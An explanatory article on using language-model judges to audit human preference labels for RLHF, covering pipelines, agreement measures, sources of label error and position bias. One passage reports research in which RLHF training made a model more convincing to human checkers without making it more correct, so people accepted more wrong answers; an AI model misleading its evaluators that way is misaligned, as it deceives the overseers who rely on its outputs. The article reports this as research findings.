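# Biases of Language-Model Judges Used to Audit Human Preference Labels

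## What does it mean to audit a human preference label with a language model?

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a human rater thought was better. Companies that build language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, collect tens of thousands of these labels and train on them. Raters make mistakes, but having a second person check a label can cost as much as the original label. To audit the labels, companies increasingly give the labelled pairs to another language model, called the judge, and recheck the labels it disagrees with. Each disagreement is called an objection, or flag.

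### From a label to a trained model

Engineers use the labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One or two language models write two answers to a prompt, and a rater reads both and marks the better one. Engineers train a reward model on many thousands of these choices, which teaches it to take a prompt and an answer and output a numerical score. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

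Most open reward models learn by the Bradley–Terry rule, which turns two scores into a probability:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, so a wrong label pushes both scores in the wrong direction. The reward model then carries the error over to answers that no person will read. A company can't simply judge the labels by how well the trained model performs, because the link between annotation quality and the final model's performance is unclear, as *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) points out.

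### The people in the pipeline

Prompts come from paid writers, templates or logs of real conversations. For *HelpSteer* (2023), an early open dataset, the labelling vendor Scale AI wrote about half of the prompts, and templates generated the rest. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) took its prompts from users' conversations with chatbots, and more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions judged the answers. People with relevant degrees judged the answers to science questions, and people with experience as software engineers judged the code.

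In the dataset from Wang and colleagues, three to five raters independently compared each pair of answers. They either chose one of six grades, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, or marked both answers as invalid, and they justified their choice in a sentence or two. Wang and colleagues then kept the three ratings closest to one another, discarded the pair if those three were more than two points apart, and averaged the rest. A "human label" in such a dataset therefore combines several people's ratings, with any outlying ratings removed, and a judge that disagrees with the label disagrees with several people. In other datasets, the label may come from one person. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the choices behind each pipeline (who annotates, under what instructions, how to validate the work, how to combine the votes) and finds that these choices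 differ strikingly among existing pipelines.

Reviewers check the raters' labels, and other reviewers check the reviewers' work. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese-language reward models, documents these layers unusually well. Two raters work on each prompt without seeing each other's answers and must reach 90% agreement. They discuss discrepancies using the written guidelines rather than personal taste, and refer any they cannot settle to a delivery team, then an operations team, then the developers. Afterwards, the delivery team re-checks 30% of the labels, the operations team independently re-checks another 30%, and researchers validate the result. A label approved at one stage can be rejected at any later stage. The teams also insert items with known answers into the reviewers' work to catch reviewers who approve labels without checking them. *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish models,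 had senior "super-annotators" monitor incoming labels in much the same way.

All these people apply a guideline. The one in *Cheems* covers harmlessness, truthfulness and helpfulness. Raters score each answer from 0 to 5, then compare answers with equal scores. Wang and colleagues asked raters of code to consider whether a snippet had enough comments. These details matter for an audit because a label counts as an error only if the rater, or a careful reviewer applying the same guidelines, would reverse it on reflection. A judge that wasn't given the rule about comments may flag a label that correctly follows it.

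### Where the AI grader enters

An audit starts once the label exists, but AI can also help the rater before then. The talk *Scalable Oversight* describes a fact-checking assistant that searches for evidence and writes a report for the rater, who then decides. Dataset creators differ on whether to allow such help. Wang and colleagues, for example, let raters search the internet but banned language-model tools.

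Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, describe one such stage in detail. The team at Skywork AI gathered 40 million answer pairs from public datasets, each pair arriving with a label attached, and put all the pairs that people had originally labelled into the first stage of the work. That stage went roughly as follows:

1. Language models described each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer would need, and a guideline for that particular pair.
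2. Fewer than 20 trained annotators verified a subset by hand, correcting the descriptions as well as the labels. They could consult search engines and language models but had to make the final decision themselves.
3. The team trained a reward model, found the hand-verified pairs it got wrong, and pulled similar pairs out of the unverified pool.
4. A group of language-model judges labelled those similar pairs. Each judge received the annotators' own guideline, minus the passages on using AI tools, and up to eight similar pairs with human labels as examples. The two answers appeared in random order. The team sampled each model repeatedly, combined its verdicts, and then combined the results across models.

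Pairs that kept their existing label went into the training set. The others went into a discard pool, and the team later tried adding them back with the labels reversed. Annotators who could not decide on a pair discarded it. In a second stage, which involved no people, a reward model accepted the pairs whose labels it agreed with, and the judges decided the rest. The pairs in this stage had not come from human labellers, so the first stage is the better example of auditing human labels.

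Commercial vendors describe something similar in less detail. According to Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale*, the company uses AI agents to review its contributors' work and requires the agents to match expert human reviewers before it deploys them. This is the company's own account, and it lacks the figures an outsider would want.

Cost is one reason to audit human labels with a language model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, gives a longer-term reason: people find it hard to supervise a system more capable than they are, so oversight of very capable systems will have to use AI as well.

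### Three ways to ask a judge

In the most direct format, the model does what the rater did and chooses between two answers. The *Cheems* prompt gives OpenAI's GPT-4o the user's question, a reference answer if one exists, criteria for that type of task, and answers A and B. The model must reply with A or B, or with C if there is no clear difference. A reply counts as an objection if it picks the opposite answer from the label.

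An auditor can also have the judge score each answer separately, and dispute the label if the answer that the rater rejected scores higher. This requires a scale that people and judges use in the same way, and Liu and colleagues gave up on scoring because they found it impractical to enforce one. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), for example, the judges could give a proof only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, while the human grader also used the numbers between. A judge that saw a mostly correct proof with a gap had to round to 1 or 6, and 6 was a pass. The judges passed 45 proofs that the human had failed, and the human had given 32 of those a 4 or 5.

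The third format breaks quality into rubric items, such as "every claim has support in the source document", and checks each separately. In *Project KALEIDOSCOPE*, Tan, Jaggi and colleagues (2026) built such a tool for public agencies in Singapore. Its judges check individual claims or whole responses against one criterion per prompt, because performance fell substantially when a prompt covered several. Rubric checks make an objection to a label easier to inspect, but someone still has to decide how to combine the items into a preference. If answer A passes on accuracy and answer B on tone, the rubric alone does not settle which answer should be preferred.

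A study can also combine formats. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), raters first score each answer alone for factual grounding, safety and format, then compare answers side by side.

### Replacing raters and auditing them

Language-model judges first became important as substitutes for human raters. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model compares two answers using a written list of principles, and its preferences replace human labels for harmlessness. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) discusses this alongside later work by Lee and colleagues, who used an off-the-shelf model to supply all the preferences and got results similar to those from human feedback on summarising and dialogue. Business Standard reported that some raters working on Google's AI through the contractor GlobalLogic told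 WIRED they feared they were training their own replacement.

When a language-model judge replaces human annotators, its average agreement with people is a sensible measure, since every verdict goes into the training data. Judges do well on this measure. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) recounts that strong judges in the MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena work agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another.

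An audit acts only on the items where the judge disagrees with the label, and a judge can do very well on average while being wrong on most of those. A judge that agreed with every label would be useless for auditing because it would never flag anything. The judges of mathematical proofs agreed with the human grader on 879 of 1,000 items, but when a stronger model blindly re-graded 40 of the disputed items, it agreed with the judges on only 18.

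*AURA* (2026) reverses the roles. The judge labels first, and people with limited time check the labels most likely to need correcting.

### The four outcomes of an audit

Suppose raters have labelled 1,000 pairs, 100 of the labels are wrong, and a judge picks the better answer 85% of the time, whether or not the label is correct. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general.

| | Judge objects | Judge does not object |
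|---|---|---|
| Label wrong (100) | 85 errors caught | 15 errors missed |
| Label right (900) | 135 false flags | 765 correct labels left alone |

The judge flags 220 labels, of which 85 are wrong. Flag precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, here 85 out of 220, or 39%. The false-flag rate is the share of correct labels that the judge flags, 135 out of 900, or 15%. Missed errors are the wrong labels that the judge doesn't flag, 15 of the 100.

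If 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, a judge that is right 85% of the time is wrong in most of its objections, because there are many more correct labels to object to than wrong ones. If only 20 labels were wrong, about 10% of the same judge's objections would be correct.

The judge agrees with the label on 780 of the 1,000 pairs, or 78%. A worse judge could also object to 220 labels but catch only 40 errors and raise 180 false flags. Its agreement rate would still be 78%, but its flag precision would be 18%, less than half the first judge's. The agreement rate therefore can't distinguish the two judges.

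Real evaluations show the same kind of split. In *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026), a judge graded 292 attempts to combine conflicting versions of a program and matched the human labels on 78.1% of them. In all of the roughly 64 disagreements, the judge rejected work that people had found acceptable. Tan and colleagues cite research that found the opposite tendency in other judges, which readily approved good outputs but often failed to reject bad ones. An audit with such a judge would raise few objections and miss many errors. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most pipelines either treat the judge's output as the truth or adjust it with rules of thumb.

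Missed errors are the hardest of the four outcomes to count, because nobody reviews a label that the judge didn't object to. An audit of preference labels therefore needs to check a random sample of the pairs on which the judge and the rater agree. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a study of AI tutors that give in to a student's mistakes, used this kind of sample with two judges. The researchers settled all 530 cases in which the judges disagreed and checked 100 random cases in which they agreed, overturning 10 of the 100.

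The table assumes that each label is either right or wrong. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people sometimes answer without holding any real preference, and for those pairs, whether the judge agrees with the label means little.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two parties give the same verdict. It is easy to read and easy to inflate, since two parties who both nearly always say "yes" will agree most of the time without looking at anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

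κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs, a company's new model competes with its old one. The rater and the judge each prefer the new model in 90 pairs. Both choose the new model in 82 pairs and both choose the old one in 2, so raw agreement is 84%. But if each independently picked the new model at random 90% of the time, they would be expected to agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. The judge agrees with the rater on 2 of the 10 pairs in which the rater prefers the old model.

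Kappa depends on how the verdicts are recorded. If an auditor shuffles the order of the answers and records "first" or "second" instead of "new" or "old", chance agreement falls to about 50%, and the same 84 agreements give a kappa of about 0.68.

A judge's agreement with human labels is hard to interpret without knowing how much humans agree with one another. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), a judge reached a kappa of 0.48 with the majority vote of human raters, which a common scale calls "moderate". Expert annotators reached only 0.724 with one another. The judge also had a false positive rate of 0.43, a weakness that readers could not infer from the word "moderate".

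For graded labels, researchers use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Filtering can raise it greatly. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), the weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after reviewers checked the work and removed unreliable raters. Wang and colleagues likewise calculated their figure of 0.89 after removing outliers and the most disputed pairs.

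### What to do with an objection

When the judge objects to a human label, the company can keep the label, replace it with the judge's verdict, drop the pair from the training data, or escalate the dispute for another human decision.

They lead to very different datasets when applied to every objection in the invented example. Ignoring all the objections leaves the original 100 wrong labels. Overriding all the disputed labels corrects 85 and spoils 135, which leaves 150 wrong, more than before the audit. Dropping every disputed pair leaves a much cleaner set of 780 pairs with 15 errors. But it also discards 135 correct labels, and probably not at random, because the pairs a judge gets wrong are likely to be the difficult ones, from which a reward model might have learned the most.

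Escalating would also bring the count down to 15, if the reviewers never erred, and would keep all 1,000 pairs. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) uses this approach for labels that mark invented facts in summaries. Two models jointly contradicted the dataset's label on roughly 9% of items, and human adjudicators ruled on up to 100 such conflicts in each of two datasets. Liu and colleagues estimate that human annotation costs 10 to 70 cents per pair, so 220 escalations would cost $22 to $154. At the same rate of objections, escalations for a dataset of a million pairs would cost $22,000 to $154,000.

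## How can a human preference label be wrong?

A judge's objection to a label is worth acting on only if the label contains a mistake that someone could correct. Suppose a rater marked a short answer as better than a long one, and the judge objects. The rater may have clicked the wrong button, which can be corrected, or may simply like short answers, in which case there is nothing to correct. The objection looks the same in both cases.

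### Six sources of unreliability

In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of unreliable labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which Anthropic's crowdworkers compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Three members of the researchers' laboratory relabelled 160 pairs. Unlike the crowdworkers, they could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad". In 25% of the pairs, the majority preferred the answer the crowdworker had rejected, and in another 25%, the majority called both answers bad.

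Yeh and colleagues then sorted the doubtful pairs by cause:

1. Mislabelling: the rejected answer is clearly better.
2. High subjectivity and lack of context: the better answer depends on facts about the user that the rater doesn't know.
3. Different criteria: one person wants a direct answer, another wants a clarifying question first.
4. Different thresholds: people notice the same flaw but disagree about how much it matters.
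5. Harmful suggestions in both answers.
6. Misinformation or irrelevant material in both answers.

Among the pairs on which the relabellers disagreed with one another, different thresholds accounted for 37%, different criteria for 29%, subjectivity for 28% and mislabelling for only 2%. But three careful people will usually agree about an obvious mistake, so a sample of their disagreements will contain few such mistakes. The 25% of labels they reversed would be a better place to look, but the published breakdown doesn't cover those. The 25% isn't an error rate either, because the relabellers reached a kappa of only 0.46 with one another and some of the reversals may reflect their own tastes.

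An auditor needs a slightly different list, because what matters for an objection is whether a correct choice exists at all.

| What happened | Is there a right answer? | What a judge could restore |
|---|---|---|
| Slip or careless click | Yes | The choice the rater meant to make |
| Misread guideline | Yes, if the guideline settles the pair | The choice the guideline requires |
| Factual error the rater could not detect | Yes | The choice the rater would make knowing the facts |
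| Neither answer better, or both bad | Not as a choice between A and B | Nothing: the correct record is a tie or a rejection of both |
| Difference of taste or values | Only the rater's own, unless the company has set a rule | Nothing, unless such a rule exists |
| Preference never firmly held | No | Nothing |

### Mistakes a judge could correct

Yeh and colleagues give a clear example of mislabelling. A user who likes the idea of board games for a date asks for other suggestions. The chosen answer keeps discussing board games, while the rejected one suggests dancing, a hike or cooking together. Almost anyone would reverse that label, so a judge that disagrees with it is correct.

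A label alone doesn't show whether the rater was careless or torn, but a record of how the rater read the answers may help. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that raters who agreed with each other re-read more often. Raters who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice disagreed more often, which the researchers interpret as indecision. A label given after one quick pass is therefore a better candidate for a careless mistake than one given after a long comparison, although these are only average tendencies.

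When a rater misreads a guideline, there is also a right answer, provided that the guideline determines which response in the pair is better. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* calls one possible role for raters "extension", in which they apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. Designers who use raters this way have no reason to keep a label they think is wrong, and a judge given the same guideline could help find such labels.

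Guidelines often leave raters to interpret the criteria. The HH-RLHF protocol let people decide what counted as helpful or harmless, so they had little to misread. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each could apply their own definition with perfect consistency, so asking the same rater twice would not expose the misunderstanding. Clearer questions seem to improve agreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed about 62% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety when they judged the two separately.

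Factual errors are harder for the rater to avoid. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that overall preference scores under-represent factuality, and that an assertive tone distorts how people judge errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. After RLHF, the model was more convincing but no better at the tasks. People's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted, rose by 24.1% on questions about long passages and 18.3% on programming problems.

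In such cases a rater might look at the pair again and make the same choice. To find the mistake, a reviewer needs time, a source to check or a program to run. A judge could help most in these cases, if it can check the facts and isn't misled by the same confident wording.

### Pairs with no better answer

In another HH-RLHF conversation, a user asks whether to rob a neighbour's house late at night. One answer discusses when neighbours are likely to notice, and the other advises being very quiet. The crowdworker had to prefer one. Yeh and colleagues attributed 39% of the pairs they called "both bad" to harmful suggestions and 36% to misinformation or irrelevance. They conclude that, without an option to reject both answers, raters had to choose arbitrarily or on some inconsequential detail.

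Near-ties are common too. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science graduate students relabel 720 HH-RLHF pairs, and the students expressed no clear preference in about 20% of their responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories and rated the two answers about the same in 18% of the pairs.

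When neither response in a pair is better but the rater and the judge must each pick a winner, they will sometimes disagree by chance. If a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 pairs had 200 like this, and both chose arbitrarily, the judge would disagree with about 100 of the rater's labels, and overriding those labels would correct no errors.

### Disagreement with a pattern

Yeh and colleagues also cite a user who wants more ideas for a visit to San Diego. The chosen answer suggests Legoland and the zoo, and the rejected one suggests shops and craft beer. Neither answer is right for every visitor, however carefully the rater chooses.

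In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined how much disagreement is of this kind. They recovered the individual ratings behind two datasets, MultiPref (four raters per pair) and HelpSteer2 (three to five). They counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different answers, leaving out pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. By this count, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Three of the researchers then assigned causes by hand to samples of these pairs, allowing several causes for each.

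| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In another 20% of the MultiPref sample, raters disagreed over two refusals that differed in manner, and in 16% they disagreed over safety-based refusals. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. Categorizing the disagreements took judgment, and the three researchers' kappas with one another were just under 0.6. Even so, random mistakes could explain most of the disagreement only if errors in the answers were much more common than the researchers found.

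An audit is risky when the rater and the judge have different preferences. If a rater prefers brief answers and the judge favours detail, the judge will repeatedly flag that rater's labels, and each override will move the dataset towards the judge's preference. Zhang and colleagues also found that language-model judges consistently pick a winner in pairs that people disagree about, so a firm verdict doesn't show that the pair has a clear winner.

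Whether the company may override such a label depends on why it asked the rater. If raters are there to apply company policy, the policy can settle a matter of taste. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* contrasts this role with two others. The company may want evidence of what a community thinks, in which case a minority opinion is an accurate part of the record and the proportion on each side should be preserved. Or it may have given a representative group the authority to decide how the system behaves, in which case replacing the group's choices with a judge's verdicts would take that decision away from them.

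Dsouza and Kovatchev had students rate each answer separately and also compare the answers in pairs. The items that caused strong disagreement were mostly different in the two formats, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers conclude that disagreement depends more on the form of the question than on the item. But each item had only two raters, so chance partly determines which items show disagreement, and that alone would reduce the overlap.

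### How often people agree

The best-known agreement figure comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced HH-RLHF. Anthropic's researchers agreed about 63% of the time with their crowdworkers, whom they had not filtered by agreement. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited new participants, whose choices matched the HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time.

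Experts do somewhat better. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. All three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Agreement was highest on law (a kappa of 0.503) and lowest on the arts (0.348).

| Work | Date | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | April 2022 | Researchers with crowdworkers | About 63% |
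| *Safe RLHF* | October 2023 | Crowdworkers with one another, overall preference | 61.65% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | January 2025 | Graduate students with one another | 59% |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | February 2026 | Experts with one another | 71.4% |
| Wu | March 2026 | Online participants with existing labels | 56.1% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | October 2026 | Ten people with themselves, three days later | 68.0% |

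These percentages are not strictly comparable because the graduate students could answer "no preference", which gave them more ways to differ. If a "no preference" from either student counts as compatible with any choice, their agreement rises to 81%, and they made opposite choices on the other 19% of the pairs.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged the same answers a second time with their earlier choices hidden. They failed to repeat their preference in 32% of cases, which differences between people can't explain. They repeated 34 of the 46 choices they had first marked "much better" (73.9%) and 17 of the 29 they had marked "slightly better" (58.6%). Stronger preferences would be expected to be more stable, but with so few comparisons the gap could be due to chance.

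Agreement rates also don't show how many labels are wrong. Anthropic's 63% agreement rate would follow if the researchers were always right and 37% of the crowdworkers' labels were wrong. It would also follow if both groups made independent mistakes on about a quarter of the pairs, or if nobody made mistakes but 74% of the pairs were toss-ups on which people agree half the time (26% + 37% = 63%). A good judge could correct many labels in the first two cases, but none in the third.

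### Wu's swapped answers

Wu tested whether people notice when someone changes their choice, using a method from psychology known as choice blindness. In a 2005 experiment, participants chose between photographs of faces and often did not notice when the experimenters gave them the one they had rejected.

Wu recruited 50 fluent English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each read 20 short conversations from HH-RLHF and chose the better of two answers. For ten of the 20, Wu then showed them a single answer on the next page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice in writing. In four of those ten, the answer shown was the one the participant had rejected. It was not marked A or B, and the other answer was no longer visible.

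Each of the 50 participants had four swaps, for a total of 200. Participants objected to 18 swaps and did not detect the other 182 (91%). Thirty-nine participants detected none of their swaps, so the other 11 made all 18 detections.

One participant chose an answer that explained how the name "morning star" might have passed from Venus to Lucifer. The next page showed the rival answer, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and sun. The participant praised the rival answer for giving specific and accurate information.

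Wu used language models to sort the 200 justifications, then checked the sorting by hand:

- 18 (9%) stated that the answer was not the one the participant had chosen.
- 69 (34.5%) gave reasons that matched the answer originally chosen.
- 42 (21%) gave reasons that matched the swapped answer.
- 71 (35.5%) were too vague to match either, such as "Good response. I like it".

The 42 justifications of the swapped answer are the strongest evidence that people can defend a choice they didn't make. The 69 that matched the original choice are evidence against this, because those participants still remembered what they had liked. Nine participants never objected during the task but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, so the 91% is a rate of not objecting and probably overstates how many people were unaware.

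Wu's result also doesn't measure how often ordinary labels are wrong, because Wu's software introduced every reversal and the participants' original choices may have been sound. Wu did not ask anyone to compare the same pair again, which would have tested whether their preferences were stable. Participants did not record how strongly they preferred one text, so the results can't show whether swaps were easier to miss when the choice was close. The texts were also short and unfamiliar, and professional raters whose screen keeps both answers in view may notice more.

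Some companies ask raters to justify each choice, expecting that a person who has to explain a misclick will notice it. The experiment casts doubt on this common safeguard, because Wu's participants wrote a justification for every swapped choice and still missed nearly all of the swaps. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that the label records what the rater meant. Companies can't assume that a language model would do better, since several of the fifteen that Wu tested also accepted choices they hadn't made.

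### A noisy record, or no preference to record?

Engineers usually assume that a rater has a preference and that the label records it imperfectly. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, make the assumption explicit by separating what a person intends from outside factors that flip the recorded choice. In its simplest form, the idea is:

P(label favours A) = (1 − f) × p + f × (1 − p)

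Here p is the probability that the person prefers A, and f is the probability that the label is flipped. If p is 90% and f is 20%, the label favours A 74% of the time. Xu and colleagues let f vary with the features of each pair, so that training can account for labels that are more likely to have been flipped.

The best argument for this view is that labels predict other people's choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a model trained on some participants' clear preferences predicted those of unseen participants with 72.8% accuracy, compared with 59.6% for a language-model judge without that training. The labels must therefore have recorded something. Inconsistent choices can also be informative. Someone who picks A on three occasions out of four has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry rule can represent as a probability of 75%. Majority voting reduces errors when raters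 make mistakes independently. If each rater is right 70% of the time, a majority vote among three raters is right 78% of the time, and among 25 raters about 98%.

Ghafouri and colleagues reply that averaging answers helps only if people have a stable underlying opinion for the average to approach. They draw on decades of survey research, beginning with Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Respondents often answer to be cooperative, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Averaging more of these answers gives a more precise estimate of the effects of the wording and setting, rather than of an existing opinion.

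Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, for cases in which one person had scored the same exchange differently on separate occasions. One rater gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, someone gave 100 to one request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to another with the same meaning. The researchers classified 25 of 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM as "non-attitudes", meaning that the rater had no preference to report. Because they selected all 44 for inconsistency, this 57% rate doesn't apply to labels in general. The ratings were also scores out of 100, and a person whose scores drift may still choose the same answer from a pair.

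The two sides also differ over whether the noise is random. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stressful working conditions could push many raters in the same direction, and averaging their labels would not remove a shared shift. This is a hypothesis, and they have no data yet. In Ghafouri and colleagues' PluriHarms data, the less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may come from the scale, since a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

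Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably do hold stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that comparing two concrete answers is easier than rating an abstract quality. The evidence fits this middle position better than either extreme. Treating labels as noisy measurements is reasonable for clear differences and much less so for close calls. A company can estimate how many of its pairs are close calls by having the same raters label a small sample again. If a rater is as likely to reverse a choice as to repeat it, there is no earlier preference to recover by correcting the label when a judge disagrees with it.

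## Does the order of the two answers change the judge's verdict?

A judge that compares two answers has position bias if it tends to choose the answer in a particular slot, first or second, whatever the answers contain. Auditors usually check for this with a swap test, in which they ask the judge about the same pair twice and reverse the order the second time. If the judge picks answer A both times, it is consistent. If it picks A and then B, its verdict has flipped, and it has chosen the same slot twice.

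In an early demonstration, Wang, Li and colleagues (*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, 2023) had ChatGPT judge its own answers against those of Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model. They could make Vicuna-13B win on 66 of 80 questions just by changing the order of the answers. A month later, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported strong position bias in every judge it tested, usually towards the answer shown first. Shi, Ma and colleagues (*Judging the Judges*, 2024) collected over 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges. They also repeated some questions with the answers in the same order and concluded that random variation could not explain the bias.

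### How often current judges flip

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) ran the swap test on models up to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It used 1,500 pairs from RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and 350 harder pairs from JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. The last column gives the number of JudgeBench pairs on which the judge chose the same position in both orders.

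| Judge | Flips, RewardBench | Flips, JudgeBench | Always first / always second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1 / 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 3.1% | 6 / 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.4% | 8.7% | 14 / 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 12.9% | 8 / 37 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.4% | 24.6% | 9 / 77 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.7% | 28.3% | 83 / 16 |
| Qwen3 32B | 8.3% | 34.7% | 27 / 94 |

The strongest models rarely change their verdict when the two answers are swapped, but they are expensive to run on a large dataset. In this study, GPT-6 Astra cost about $12 per 1,000 judgments, compared with 39 cents for GPT-4.1 mini.

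Small open models are less consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that Llama-3-8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 76% of 1,120 pairs. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026), four models with at most 8 billion parameters changed their verdicts on 32% to 50% of JudgeBench pairs. Their original verdicts were right 47% to 51% of the time on those pairs, which is about chance, and 60% to 69% of the time on the rest.

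Order doesn't cause every flip. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that two judges sometimes changed their verdicts between identical runs, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's output repeatable. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 changed 5 of 96 verdicts when asked again in the same order, about the same rate as its flips after a swap. GPT-4.1 mini changed none of 96, so order probably explains its flips. An auditor can separate order effects from run-to-run variation by also repeating some pairs in the same order.

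Repetition alone can't detect position bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 judges the same pairs in both orders and measured how far each judge's rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%. The difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two judges with the largest differences, were also among the most repeatable.

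A judge can also flip often without favouring either slot overall. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the first slot 49.7% of the time on JudgeBench because its 14 flips towards the first slot nearly cancelled its 16 towards the second. The flip rate and the overall preference for a slot therefore need separate measurements.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) calls position bias negligible in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test used 50 pairs of identical answers, for which the correct verdict was a tie. This is a weak test, because the judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* also called identical answers a tie but were strongly biased when the answers differed. Norman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with different answers and found that the share of times it chose the first one was 12.5 percentage points from an even split.

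### Which slot, and on which pairs?

The same model's bias can change direction or size from one test to another. Qwen3 32B favoured the first answer more often on RewardBench (80 pairs to 44) but the second on JudgeBench. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. But when it compared summaries for *BayesJudge* (2026), 273 of its 329 order-dependent verdicts favoured the second answer and 27 the first. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second answer on 794 summary pairs and the first on one, though Norman and colleagues measured a difference of only 4.1 points for it on chat answers. A company therefore has to measure the bias on its own data, with its own prompt.

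Verdicts flip more often when the two answers seem close in quality. Shi and colleagues found that the quality gap had a strong effect, while prompt length had little. They measured the gap by how far a model's win rate against a fixed opponent was from 50%, counting each flipped verdict as half a win. This makes part of the relationship automatic, because if every verdict flipped, the win rate would be 50% and the measured gap would be zero.

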